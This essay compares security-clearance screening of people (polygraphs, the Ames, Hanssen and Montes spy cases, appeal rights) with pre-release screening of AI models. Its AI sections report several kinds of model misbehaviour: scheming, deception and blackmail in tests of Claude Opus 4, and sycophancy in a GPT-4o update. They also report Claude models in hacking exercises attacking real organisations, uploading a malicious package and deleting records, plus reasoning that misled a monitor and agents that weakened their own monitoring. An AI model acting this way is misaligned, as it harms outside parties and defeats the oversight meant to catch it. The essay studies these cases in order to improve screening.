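Officials who cannot observe the outcomes of screening must use other grounds to decide how much of it to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how one such programme began and was later cut back. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and until 1999 it had used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents. Then intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets, and suspicion fell on a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee.

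In March 1999 the department began giving people in high-risk programmes the counterintelligence version of the test. It hoped to deter leaks and learn of them sooner, to grant interim clearances faster, and to give employees under suspicion a quick way to resolve the matter. Over the next seven years, the number of people the programme was meant to cover changed repeatedly:

| Date | Decision or proposal | People covered |
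|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | about 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes an expansion | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress orders a larger one | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says fewer tests would do | 800 |
| April 2003 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposes to keep the programme | potentially more than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow recommends a cut | about 4,500 |
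| 2006 | The final rule ends routine screening | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Congress overrode Richardson and in 2000 extended the programme again, to people with access to especially sensitive intelligence. Scientists at the laboratories objected that the test had no sound scientific basis. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's review, then under way.

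Abraham at first kept the programme after the council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees. He argued that the department used a failed test only to start an investigation, as the council had advised. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that relying on such a test could create false confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici called the system an affront. Five months later, McSlarrow recommended the cut.

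Under the 2006 rule, the department tests people when it has evidence of a problem such as a hidden foreign relationship, when it is investigating a specific incident, or when another agency requires a test for joint work. It also kept random tests, which are still screening because nobody suspects the people selected. The department defended them by citing the council's own finding that unpredictable tests probably deter more than scheduled ones.

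According to the Congressional Research Service, the argument was about accuracy and deterrence. Neither side relied on a count of spies caught or of loyal people wrongly accused. The evidence that helped change the policy came from outside the programme, mostly from studies of tests about specific incidents. A government workshop report sent to Congress in 2006 concluded that more data on real security compromises would be "exceptionally useful" for developing better methods.

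### AI models that developers have held back

AI developers publish no equivalent of a denial rate, so the record of withheld models consists of individual announcements. Most of the prominent announcements in 2025 and 2026 were about people misusing the models.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could also help attackers.

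Predicted misbehaviour came closest to deciding a release in the case of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card (2025), the safety report published with the model, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, concluded that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version in May 2025. This released version was the one that often resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's staged experiment. Although the scenario was designed to provoke misconduct, the result is a reason to doubt that the extra training had removed the underlying disposition.

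Retraining also makes refusals hard to count, because a developer could reject many versions for bad behaviour and still appear never to have refused a model. The early version of Opus 4 never reached the public, but Anthropic did release a model called Claude Opus 4, so a list of withheld models would not include the early version. The FBI's denial rate similarly leaves out applicants whom the personnel office turns away first.

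In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking future launches, even if it can't measure them perfectly.

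On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause is about customers, so it is not a precedent for rejecting a model as untrustworthy. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

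The delay in training resembles screening more closely, because alignment work is meant to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and nobody could have tested a model that did not yet exist. The delay is a precaution about future models in general, combined with security concerns, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

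No developer in these cases permanently withheld a finished model because it expected the model to misbehave. Such models may be rare, or developers may retrain them before outsiders hear of them, or release them anyway. Developers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, because calling a model too powerful for criminals to have advertises the company's skill, while calling it deceitful gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

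Developers can keep testing a model after withholding it, so they could check their decisions in a way that clearance agencies cannot. To estimate how often they withhold a model wrongly, they would have to record each version they withhold and the misbehaviour they expect from it, then give it realistic work in a closed environment and count how often the predictions come true.

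## Cases in which screening failed

Programme records show little about how an agency misses a spy, but after three of the worst American cases, official investigators reconstructed what each spy's employers had known and when.

### Aldrich Ames and his wife's rich family

Aldrich Ames passed a polygraph test when he joined the CIA full time in 1962, after telling the examiner that he and a friend had once drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with an envelope containing a few secrets and a request for $50,000. By then he ran counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations, so he knew of almost every source the agency had inside Soviet intelligence. He revealed around ten of them that June and kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Soviet authorities executed ten of the agents the CIA lost.

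Ames had given his employers reasons to worry before he contacted the KGB. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and was once too drunk after a traffic accident in Mexico City to recognise the embassy officer who came to help. A supervisor there asked headquarters to have him assessed for alcohol abuse. He got one counselling session, and his next division never heard about the problem. His divorce then left him with about $46,000 in debts and payments to his former wife. That is less than the network engineer owes, but Ames said it first made him think of selling secrets.

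In May 1986, a year after Ames started spying, the CIA gave him a routine polygraph. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he had worked on recruiting Soviets himself and was nervous about being approached in Rome, his next posting. The examiner repeated the questions, accepted the explanation and passed him. FBI examiners who studied the charts in 1993 saw unresolved deception on that question, and more on the questions about leaking secrets. But the FBI already suspected him by then, so their reading is poor evidence of what a neutral examiner would have seen in 1986.

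Ames's spending was easier to interpret. Between 1985 and 1993 he took home $336,164 in pay and spent at least $1.4 million, including $540,000 in cash for a house. He told people his wife came from a wealthy Colombian family. In November 1989 a colleague who knew this was untrue reported him. The only investigator on the case found that the house had no mortgage and that Ames had made three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case, and other leads came in that seemed more urgent.

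The CIA finally reinvestigated Ames in the spring of 1991. One co-worker said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who read the findings saw no counterintelligence concern in them. The findings arrived on the day of Ames's next polygraph, too late for the examiner to use. Ames's responses indicated deception when he was asked about hidden foreign contacts, but a different examiner passed him four days later. Neither examiner asked about the house or the cash, because the investigators wanted the test to look routine. The first examiner wrote that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

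The result did harm because the investigators suspected Ames less once he had passed. Then a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very little information, that Ames's in-laws were well off, and the inquiry into Ames's finances stopped until the following spring.

Bank records eventually exposed Ames. A joint CIA and FBI team had listed 198 employees with access to the betrayed cases and picked out 29 for closer attention. In 1992 the team obtained records from his banks and credit card companies and found that many of his deposits followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA could have asked for those records in 1990, but its security officials later said they had not known the law allowed it.

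### Robert Hanssen's one reinvestigation

The FBI hired Robert Hanssen in 1976. He was a former Chicago policeman and a certified accountant with a business degree, and the background check gave no sign that he would spy. He first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001.

The CIA had at least tested Ames repeatedly. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph or asked him for a detailed financial disclosure, and it reinvestigated him once in 25 years. The investigators who did that check, in 1996, could not see his personnel file or credit reports, did not interview him, and spoke mainly to references he had supplied. The check still raised several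 warning signs, but nobody resolved them.

Hanssen also seemed very different from Ames. He had six children, attended mass every day, and had no problem with alcohol, drugs or gambling. The inspector general thought that traits he brought to the FBI, such as low self-esteem and a fascination with espionage, probably did more to make him a spy than anything that happened to him there. If that is right, an ordinary background check could not have detected the disposition he already had when the FBI hired him.

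Hanssen's colleagues had better evidence later. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and told a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the inspector general concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to act on and had dismissed it. Hanssen later broke into his colleagues' computers and reported it himself, as though he had been demonstrating a security flaw. He also searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see if anyone was investigating him. The system could have produced a record of those searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation.

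None of these clues led to his arrest. Graves recounts that the FBI identified him in late 2000 from evidence, some of it physical, supplied by a Russian source. The evidence included a recording on which colleagues recognised his voice.

Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection "very great", and that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. A presidential order already required the FBI to collect such disclosures, but it did not do so, according to the Webster commission (Los Angeles Times, *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*). After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers proposed random polygraphs, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. Hanssen's account deserves some caution because a convicted spy has reasons to blame lax security, but Ames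 similarly said that he might not have started if he had known that he would face a polygraph the next year. A test that fails to catch spies may still deter some people from spying, provided they don't know how often it fails.

### Ana Montes, the model employee

Ana Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in 1979. The FBI investigated her the following year, heard only praise, and she became eligible for Top Secret material. She later took a master's course at Johns Hopkins University, where her anger at American policy in Nicaragua attracted the attention of a fellow student who was working for Cuba. In December 1984 she agreed over dinner in New York to help the Cubans, and in March 1985 she secretly visited Cuba for the first time as an agent. Six months later she started work as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

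By the time the DIA considered her, Montes had already been to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) reports that the DIA did not yet polygraph applicants. In February 1986 the agency gave her access to especially sensitive intelligence before her background investigation was complete, relying partly on the FBI's check from 1980. One Justice Department official had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy on Nicaragua. She told the investigator that citizens had a right to disagree with their government, and the DIA cleared her.

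In her 1991 reinvestigation, Montes admitted to a false statement on her original application, apparently about past drug use. The reviewer noted that she seemed inclined to "twist the truth", but the lie was six years old and the agency renewed her access. Five colleagues and supervisors had spoken well of her. The next year she used privacy law to request her own security file, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans. She had passed a polygraph by 1994.

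She had few of the weaknesses that had made Ames conspicuous. She lived modestly, won awards, and said she would have refused payment. Because guards at the DIA searched bags at random, she memorised secrets and wrote them down at home. Ames had carried several pounds of documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency had stopped searching bags.

A colleague raised a concern about Montes in 1996, but a DIA review found too little to justify an investigation. Four years later, the official who had interviewed her learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and remembered her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. The inspector general praised the investigation conducted once she became a suspect, but one defence counterintelligence official said of how she became one, "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

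### When the spies turned

| | Joined the government | Began spying | Checks passed after that | What exposed the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1962 | 1985 | Polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, reinvestigation in 1991 | Bank deposits that matched his meetings |
| Hanssen | 1976 | 1979 | Reinvestigation in 1996 | Evidence from a Russian source |
| Montes | 1979 | 1984–85 | Two background investigations and a polygraph | An old concern that fitted an FBI search |

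Ames had worked at the CIA for 23 years before he sold any secrets, so no test in 1962 could have detected a plan to spy. The FBI's favourable report on Montes in 1980 may also have been accurate when it was written, but she was already a Cuban agent when the DIA cleared her. Research by the Pentagon's personnel security centre suggests that the DIA clearance is the unusual case, since few Americans convicted of espionage had sought their jobs in order to spy.

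This is a good reason to check people again after they get access. But all three passed at least one later check, so repeating the checks helps only if the later ones examine something informative, such as bank records, and someone acts on the findings.

Rejecting someone who already knows secrets can also create the danger that the rejection is meant to prevent. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about its Moscow operations as part of his training. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the agency abruptly dismissed him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes the problems that the polygraph revealed as serious, but Howard still knew about the operations after he was dismissed. He grew bitter, and in late 1984 he decided to retaliate by betraying them to the KGB.

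### The wrong suspects

While Ames was in Rome, CIA investigators were looking into another officer in his division who had long had trouble with polygraphs and was spending far more than his or her salary. The officer proved that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, and the inquiry found no connection with the lost agents. The CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations, while Ames, whose story about family money was false, kept his access. For a year, the inquiry also occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost cases.

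The FBI made a worse mistake in its search for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. It decided early on that the spy worked at the CIA, and settled on one officer there. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, but the team believed it had identified him through an objective and scientific process, and it treated his ambiguous behaviour as confirmation. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report presenting the officer as a spy, although several senior managers doubted it. Hanssen found the case in the FBI's computer system and learned the officer's name. The FBI later exonerated the officer.

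The case of Wen Ho Lee is less clear-cut. Lee, a Los Alamos scientist and American citizen born in Taiwan, was suspected of passing weapons secrets to China. In December 1998, examiners working for the Energy Department judged that he had passed a polygraph. FBI specialists later disagreed with their reading of the charts, much as they had with the CIA's reading of Ames's. The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999. That December, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

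Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of copying nuclear weapons data onto tapes, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. The judge apologised to him for the way he had been held. Lee's supporters argued that officials had singled him out because of his Chinese ancestry, which the officials denied.

Whether Lee was a false positive depends on whether the screener was looking for spies or for broken rules, as with the 85 people who reacted strongly in the Energy Department's screening. Lee's conduct was relevant, since Ames, Hanssen and Montes had all broken rules too.

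### Claude models on the open internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, one of OpenAI's test agents had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

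All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The most alarming case was Claude Mythos 5, which registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, one of them leaked a password, and the model used that password to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with the same name as its fictional target and recognised that the company was real, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.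 An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Earlier tests had shown milder warning signs. Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords. The audits before release had found no sign of anything this serious, but they had never included an exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution. Like the CIA with Ames, Anthropic had relevant facts on file and underestimated their significance.

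No one noticed the attacks as they happened, either. Anthropic found them by searching old transcripts after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The FBI could also have found Hanssen's searches for his own name by searching old records.

Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it treated them mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that it had been reckless about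 the harm.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a new monitoring system that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The system concluded that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Ames's polygraph examiner made a similar mistake in 1986 by accepting a plausible explanation from Ames.

The comparison with spies has limits. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond the assigned task, so these models behaved less like Ames than like a reckless contractor who ignores signs that he is in the wrong building. The models also did not turn after they were screened. A model's weights stay the same unless someone retrains it, so the tests more likely failed to bring out a tendency that was already there.

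McKerchar argued that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment, and Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its own incidents. Poor containment is a good reason to build better barriers, but it does not explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI later disclosed more cases of misbehaving agents, including some that weakened the monitoring of their own work.

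### From a case to a rate

One documented case can prove that a spy can pass a polygraph, or that a model can pass an audit and then attack a real company. It can also show where the process broke down, which a refusal rate cannot. But people write inquiry reports about failures, and only about those they discover. The official who said Montes's capture was lucky also thought "we only really catch the dumb spies". If so, the known cases are not representative even of spies.

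The warning signs in these reports also look stronger to a reader who knows how the cases ended. After reviewing 90 employees in one office for a possible spy, a CIA investigator came up with ten suspects in 1988 and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Ames said that others in his directorate drank much more than he did. None of the inquiries counted the heavy drinkers who stayed loyal, so they couldn't show whether heavy drinking predicts betrayal. Unexplained wealth was probably a better sign, since Ames was apparently the only one of the 29 priority suspects known to have it, but it had already led investigators to the officer with the inheritance.

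Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in July, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. The company wrote that it had to be careful about drawing conclusions from the incidents because they "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". It noted that one model had recognised that its target was real and stopped without being told to. But when researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop the first time was probably luck.

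Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran it repeatedly. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates apply to one contrived situation and do not show how often such situations arise. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result does not show what they would do to a real company.

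## Notice, reasons and appeal for those refused

An innocent person can clear up a suspicion only after learning what it is. The CIA officer who came under suspicion while Ames was in Rome could explain the money by proving that a spouse had inherited it. Others have had to answer accusations without seeing them in full or ever seeing their accusers. American rules on notice and appeal for contractors' staff grew out of one such case.

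### An engineer and his unseen accusers

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) concerned William Greene, who joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) as a junior engineer in 1937 and became its general manager, earning $18,000 a year. The Navy used a flight simulator and a rocket launcher he had helped develop. The armed services cleared him three times in 1949 and 1950. In December 1951, a military board revoked his clearances because of people he had associated with between 1943 and 1947.

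At a hearing the next month, Greene said that the suspect people were friends of his former wife, whose politics he did not share, and that he had visited the Soviet embassy to sell ERCO's products. The company's executives confirmed his reason for going to the embassy, and a review board restored his access to Secret work. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy reversed the board's decision without a hearing. ERCO had no work for a manager who could not enter the plant, so it dismissed him. When ERCO asked to discuss the decision, the Navy replied that discussion would "serve no useful purpose". Greene could not find another job in aviation and became a draughtsman for an architectural firm at $4,400 a year.

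Greene got a second hearing a year after losing his job. The government called no witnesses. Board members questioned him using reports of what informants had told investigators, but such boards never met the informants and normally did not question the investigators either. In one report, an unnamed source said that, according to a man called Hess, a man called Harry had said he knew a young engineer who was "a good friend of ours and of our cause". Greene could not question any of the three. The board asked his witnesses whether there were beds without mattresses in his house and whether his former wife received guests in overalls. The charges also included a dinner in 1947 that several Supreme Court justices had attended.

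The board ruled against him and would not give him its detailed findings. Nearly three years after the Navy's letter, he received a summary of them. In it, the board added that it doubted his honesty as a witness, which was the first time anyone had called him untrustworthy.

Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when a government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show it is untrue. This matters most when the evidence comes from witnesses, who may misremember, lie or act from malice. But the Court decided only that neither the President nor Congress had authorised the Pentagon to take away people's professions without letting them confront their accusers. It left open whether the Constitution would allow such a system if either had authorised it.

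Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court showed little willingness to build on Greene's case. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the commander of a naval gun factory had barred Rachel Brawner, a cook in its cafeteria, on security grounds and without a hearing. The Court upheld his decision by five votes to four, partly because she could still work as a cook anywhere else.

### What the 1960 order gave and kept back

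President Eisenhower supplied the missing authority within eight months of Warren's opinion. Under the White House's *Executive Order 10865* (1960), a department may not finally refuse a contractor's employee a clearance until the employee has had:

- a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits
- a chance to reply in writing, under oath
- time to prepare for a personal appearance, and a chance to present evidence there
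- the right to bring a lawyer
- a chance to cross-examine people who have made adverse statements on disputed points
- a written decision with a finding on each allegation

The order also provides that a refusal is in no sense a finding about the person's loyalty.

Each right has exceptions. The department can use a secret informant's statement without cross-examination if the agency supplying it certifies that the informant gathers intelligence for the government and that naming them would do substantial harm. It can also use a statement from someone who cannot testify because of death, illness or another cause that the head of the department finds "good and sufficient", and it can rely on classified documents that the applicant cannot inspect. In all these cases the applicant gets a summary, as far as security allows, and only the head of the department can decide against them, after personally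 reviewing the case. The head of the department can also skip the whole procedure when national security requires it, and nobody can challenge that decision under the order.

Under these rules, Greene could probably have questioned the old friends who told investigators that he parroted his wife's opinions. But if the story about Hess and Harry came from a working informant, he would have received a summary instead of a chance to question the source, and a summary of third-hand gossip may be impossible to rebut.

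In *Greene*, the government argued that people would stop reporting subversion if it named them. That is a good reason to protect a source inside a foreign embassy, but a much weaker one to protect a former dinner guest. The order roughly follows this distinction, although "good and sufficient" cause leaves a department a lot of discretion.

### A refusal from notice to appeal

The Pentagon's rules for contractors' staff provide an appeal, which the 1960 order does not require. The Justice Department described the process in its 1988 brief in *Hill v. Department of the Air Force*: a statement of reasons, a reply, a hearing with cross-examination, written findings, and review by an expert appeal board, which also had to give a written opinion. The sequence is much the same today, and an administrative judge runs the hearing.

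Linda Dorfmont, whose lawsuit later helped to close the courts to such cases, went through every stage. According to the Justice Department's 1991 brief, *Dorfmont v. Brown*, she was an engineer at Hughes Aircraft who needed help with a programming language. She posted three packets of sensitive but unclassified company data to a friend who knew the language, a Bulgarian serving a life sentence for his part in an attempted hijacking. Prison staff intercepted two of them. After a four-day hearing, the examiner found that she had shown "appallingly poor judgment". The appeal board sent the case back because the examiner had wrongly excluded evidence and had not properly explained whom he believed. He considered the evidence, gave his reasons and reached the same result, which the board upheld.

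For the network engineer with the hospital bills, these stages could matter more. Her statement of reasons would list the $70,000 debt under the guideline on finances. She could admit the debt, produce the bills and her repayment records, and bring a witness to say that she does not gamble. Doubt still counts against her, so she would have to persuade the judge. She would normally wait without access, and possibly without a job.

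If the same engineer worked directly for the government, she would have fewer rights at the hearing. The U.S. Code (2012) calls for minimum standards under which federal employees learn the reasons for a refusal and can respond before it becomes final. The White House's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), an executive order, sets out the details:

| | Contractor's employee | Federal employee |
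|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, as far as security permits | Yes, as far as security permits |
| Reply | In writing, under oath | In writing |
| Appearance in person | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-examination | Yes, with exceptions | No right under the order |
| Appeal | Expert appeal board | Panel of at least three, two from outside the security field |

Individual agencies can offer their employees more than this minimum. But the difference is hard to justify, because an engineer can do the same harm with a secret no matter who employs her.

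Thomas Hill was covered first by the rules for government employees and later by those for contractors. He was a civilian researcher on space weapons for the Air Force, which suspended his clearance and dismissed him in 1985 for misusing government telephones and taking records from a former supervisor's desk. He later found work with a defence contractor and obtained a new clearance. When he sued over the suspension, the Justice Department pointed out that if he lost the new clearance he could have a hearing with cross-examination, under rules that had not covered him as a government employee. To the charge of unfairness, the government answered that Hill could have disputed the same facts when he appealed against his dismissal, but had not. That answer is fair in Hill's case, but it would not apply to an employee like Egan, because the board that heard Egan's dismissal could not examine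 the refusal of his clearance.

### Claims that no court will hear

Since *Egan*, courts have mostly left the merits of a refusal to the agency, and some have done so even when the refusal may have violated the Constitution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* recounts the case of Mahmoud Hegab, who worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He said the agency had revoked his clearance because his wife worked for an Islamic charity, had attended a Saudi-funded academic institution and had joined an anti-war demonstration. The agency disputed that these were its reasons. The trial judge dismissed the case, holding that he could not review the decision even if the government had violated the Constitution. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Hegab's appeal.

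The judge's position is hard to reconcile with *Webster v. Doe*, in which the Supreme Court let a man whom the CIA had dismissed over his homosexuality bring constitutional claims. The government argued in its brief against Hill that *Webster* concerned a dismissal, not a clearance, and that *Egan* would be "hardly worth the effort" if anyone could get round it by invoking the Constitution. The second argument has some merit, because almost any disappointed applicant can allege bias. But government lawyers have disagreed on the question. In 1997 an internal Justice Department working group wrote that *Webster* appeared to require courts to hear some constitutional claims, and proposed a narrow form of review. The Federation of American Scientists found no sign that anyone had acted on the proposal.

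### When the rule itself is prejudiced

A hearing can establish whether an allegation is true, but it doesn't help if the allegation should not have counted. From 1953, federal rules treated homosexuality as a security concern, and the government turned away thousands of gay men and lesbians. A good lawyer and a fair judge would have done little for a gay applicant, since the allegation was usually true.

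In *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990), an association of gay technology workers in California challenged the Pentagon's practice of putting gay applicants through longer investigations than others. They won in the trial court but lost in the Ninth Circuit. The Pentagon argued that Soviet intelligence targeted gay people. The appeals court held that this gave the policy a rational basis, even if the Soviets were wrong to think gay people easier to recruit.

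This reasoning overlooked how the policy added to the danger, since a gay engineer was easier to blackmail if exposure would cost him his clearance. President Clinton's 1995 order ended the practice, more than forty years after the rule began, by forbidding agencies to draw any inference from sexual orientation alone. Individual appeals could not have produced this change to the guideline.

### Revocation as reprisal

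In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers for three decades. He gave no individual reasons in the memorandum, stating only that their access was "no longer in the national interest". In August 2025 he revoked 37 more clearances, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

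Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against him while the case continued. Ali found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali reasoned that *Egan* stops courts from second-guessing a prediction about national security, but not from reviewing a constitutional challenge to how the government revoked a clearance. The government had revoked Zaid's without any individual process. Ali thought the revocation had probably violated the First Amendment, due process and the right of Zaid's clients to choose their lawyer.

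According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, the government argues in its appeal brief that the Constitution lets the President decide who is trustworthy enough to see secrets, that courts have no standards for assessing predictions of trustworthiness, and that nobody is entitled to a clearance.

Government lawyers took the same position in the case of four law firms whose clearances Trump had ordered suspended, among other penalties. Four trial courts had struck down those orders. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May 2026 that courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even race or religion. Paul Clement, representing the firms, objected that the President had skipped the careful 13-step analysis that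 agencies normally make of each person, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The government relied on an earlier decision, *Lee v. Garland*. The Texas Lawbook reports that Clement answered that *Lee* was about specific individuals, not the entire staff of several firms.

I think Ali and Clement have the stronger argument. The case for deferring to a forecast depends on someone with expertise having made one, and nobody can forecast the conduct of every employee of a law firm in a single order. But requiring individual review protects people less than it may seem to. When the government agreed in January 2026 to obey the injunction, it left open whether agencies would try to revoke Zaid's clearance again, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. An agency that wants to punish a critic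 can go through all thirteen guidelines and still find a reason for doubt, though it would at least have to write down reasons that other people could check.

In the case of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, the government by contrast made a specific accusation. It revoked his clearance in August 2026, claiming he had disclosed sensitive information about a jet that Qatar had given Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and has hired Zaid. A hearing could settle much of this dispute, since it is about what he said and whether it was secret.

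Courts have been more willing to require procedural protections when the government has dismissed someone outright. In July 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel ruled that the CIA and ODNI must let intelligence officers fired over diversity work appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to review the ruling.

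### How much procedure is enough

Hearings cost money and take time, so courts need a way to decide when they are worth it. The usual test comes from Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him it thought he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, and received the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

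Powell wrote that the answer depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost partly because the decision about his health rested mainly on medical reports, which a hearing was less likely to correct than, for example, a hostile neighbour's testimony. Greene's case was nearly the opposite. He had lost his profession over gossip that a few questions to the informants might have discredited.

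Legally, the test applies only when the government threatens someone's "liberty" or "property", and courts that follow *Dorfmont* hold that a clearance is neither. A model currently has no such rights, though its developer may. But the three factors are a sensible guide to designing any screening procedure, even when no court requires the test.

### The test applied to a refused model

The hospital in the earlier example wants a model to search its patient-record software for flaws, but an outside tester has judged the model likely to sabotage its users' work. The tester's report might lead a regulator to stop the developer from releasing the model to anyone, or it might lead the hospital to use the model but require an engineer to approve each change it makes.

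The private interest at stake is much larger when a model is refused release than when it is refused autonomy, so a refusal of release deserves much more procedural protection. Without release, the developer loses its revenue from the model and no hospital can use it. Refusing autonomy takes up some engineers' time at one hospital, which can reverse the decision in an afternoon.

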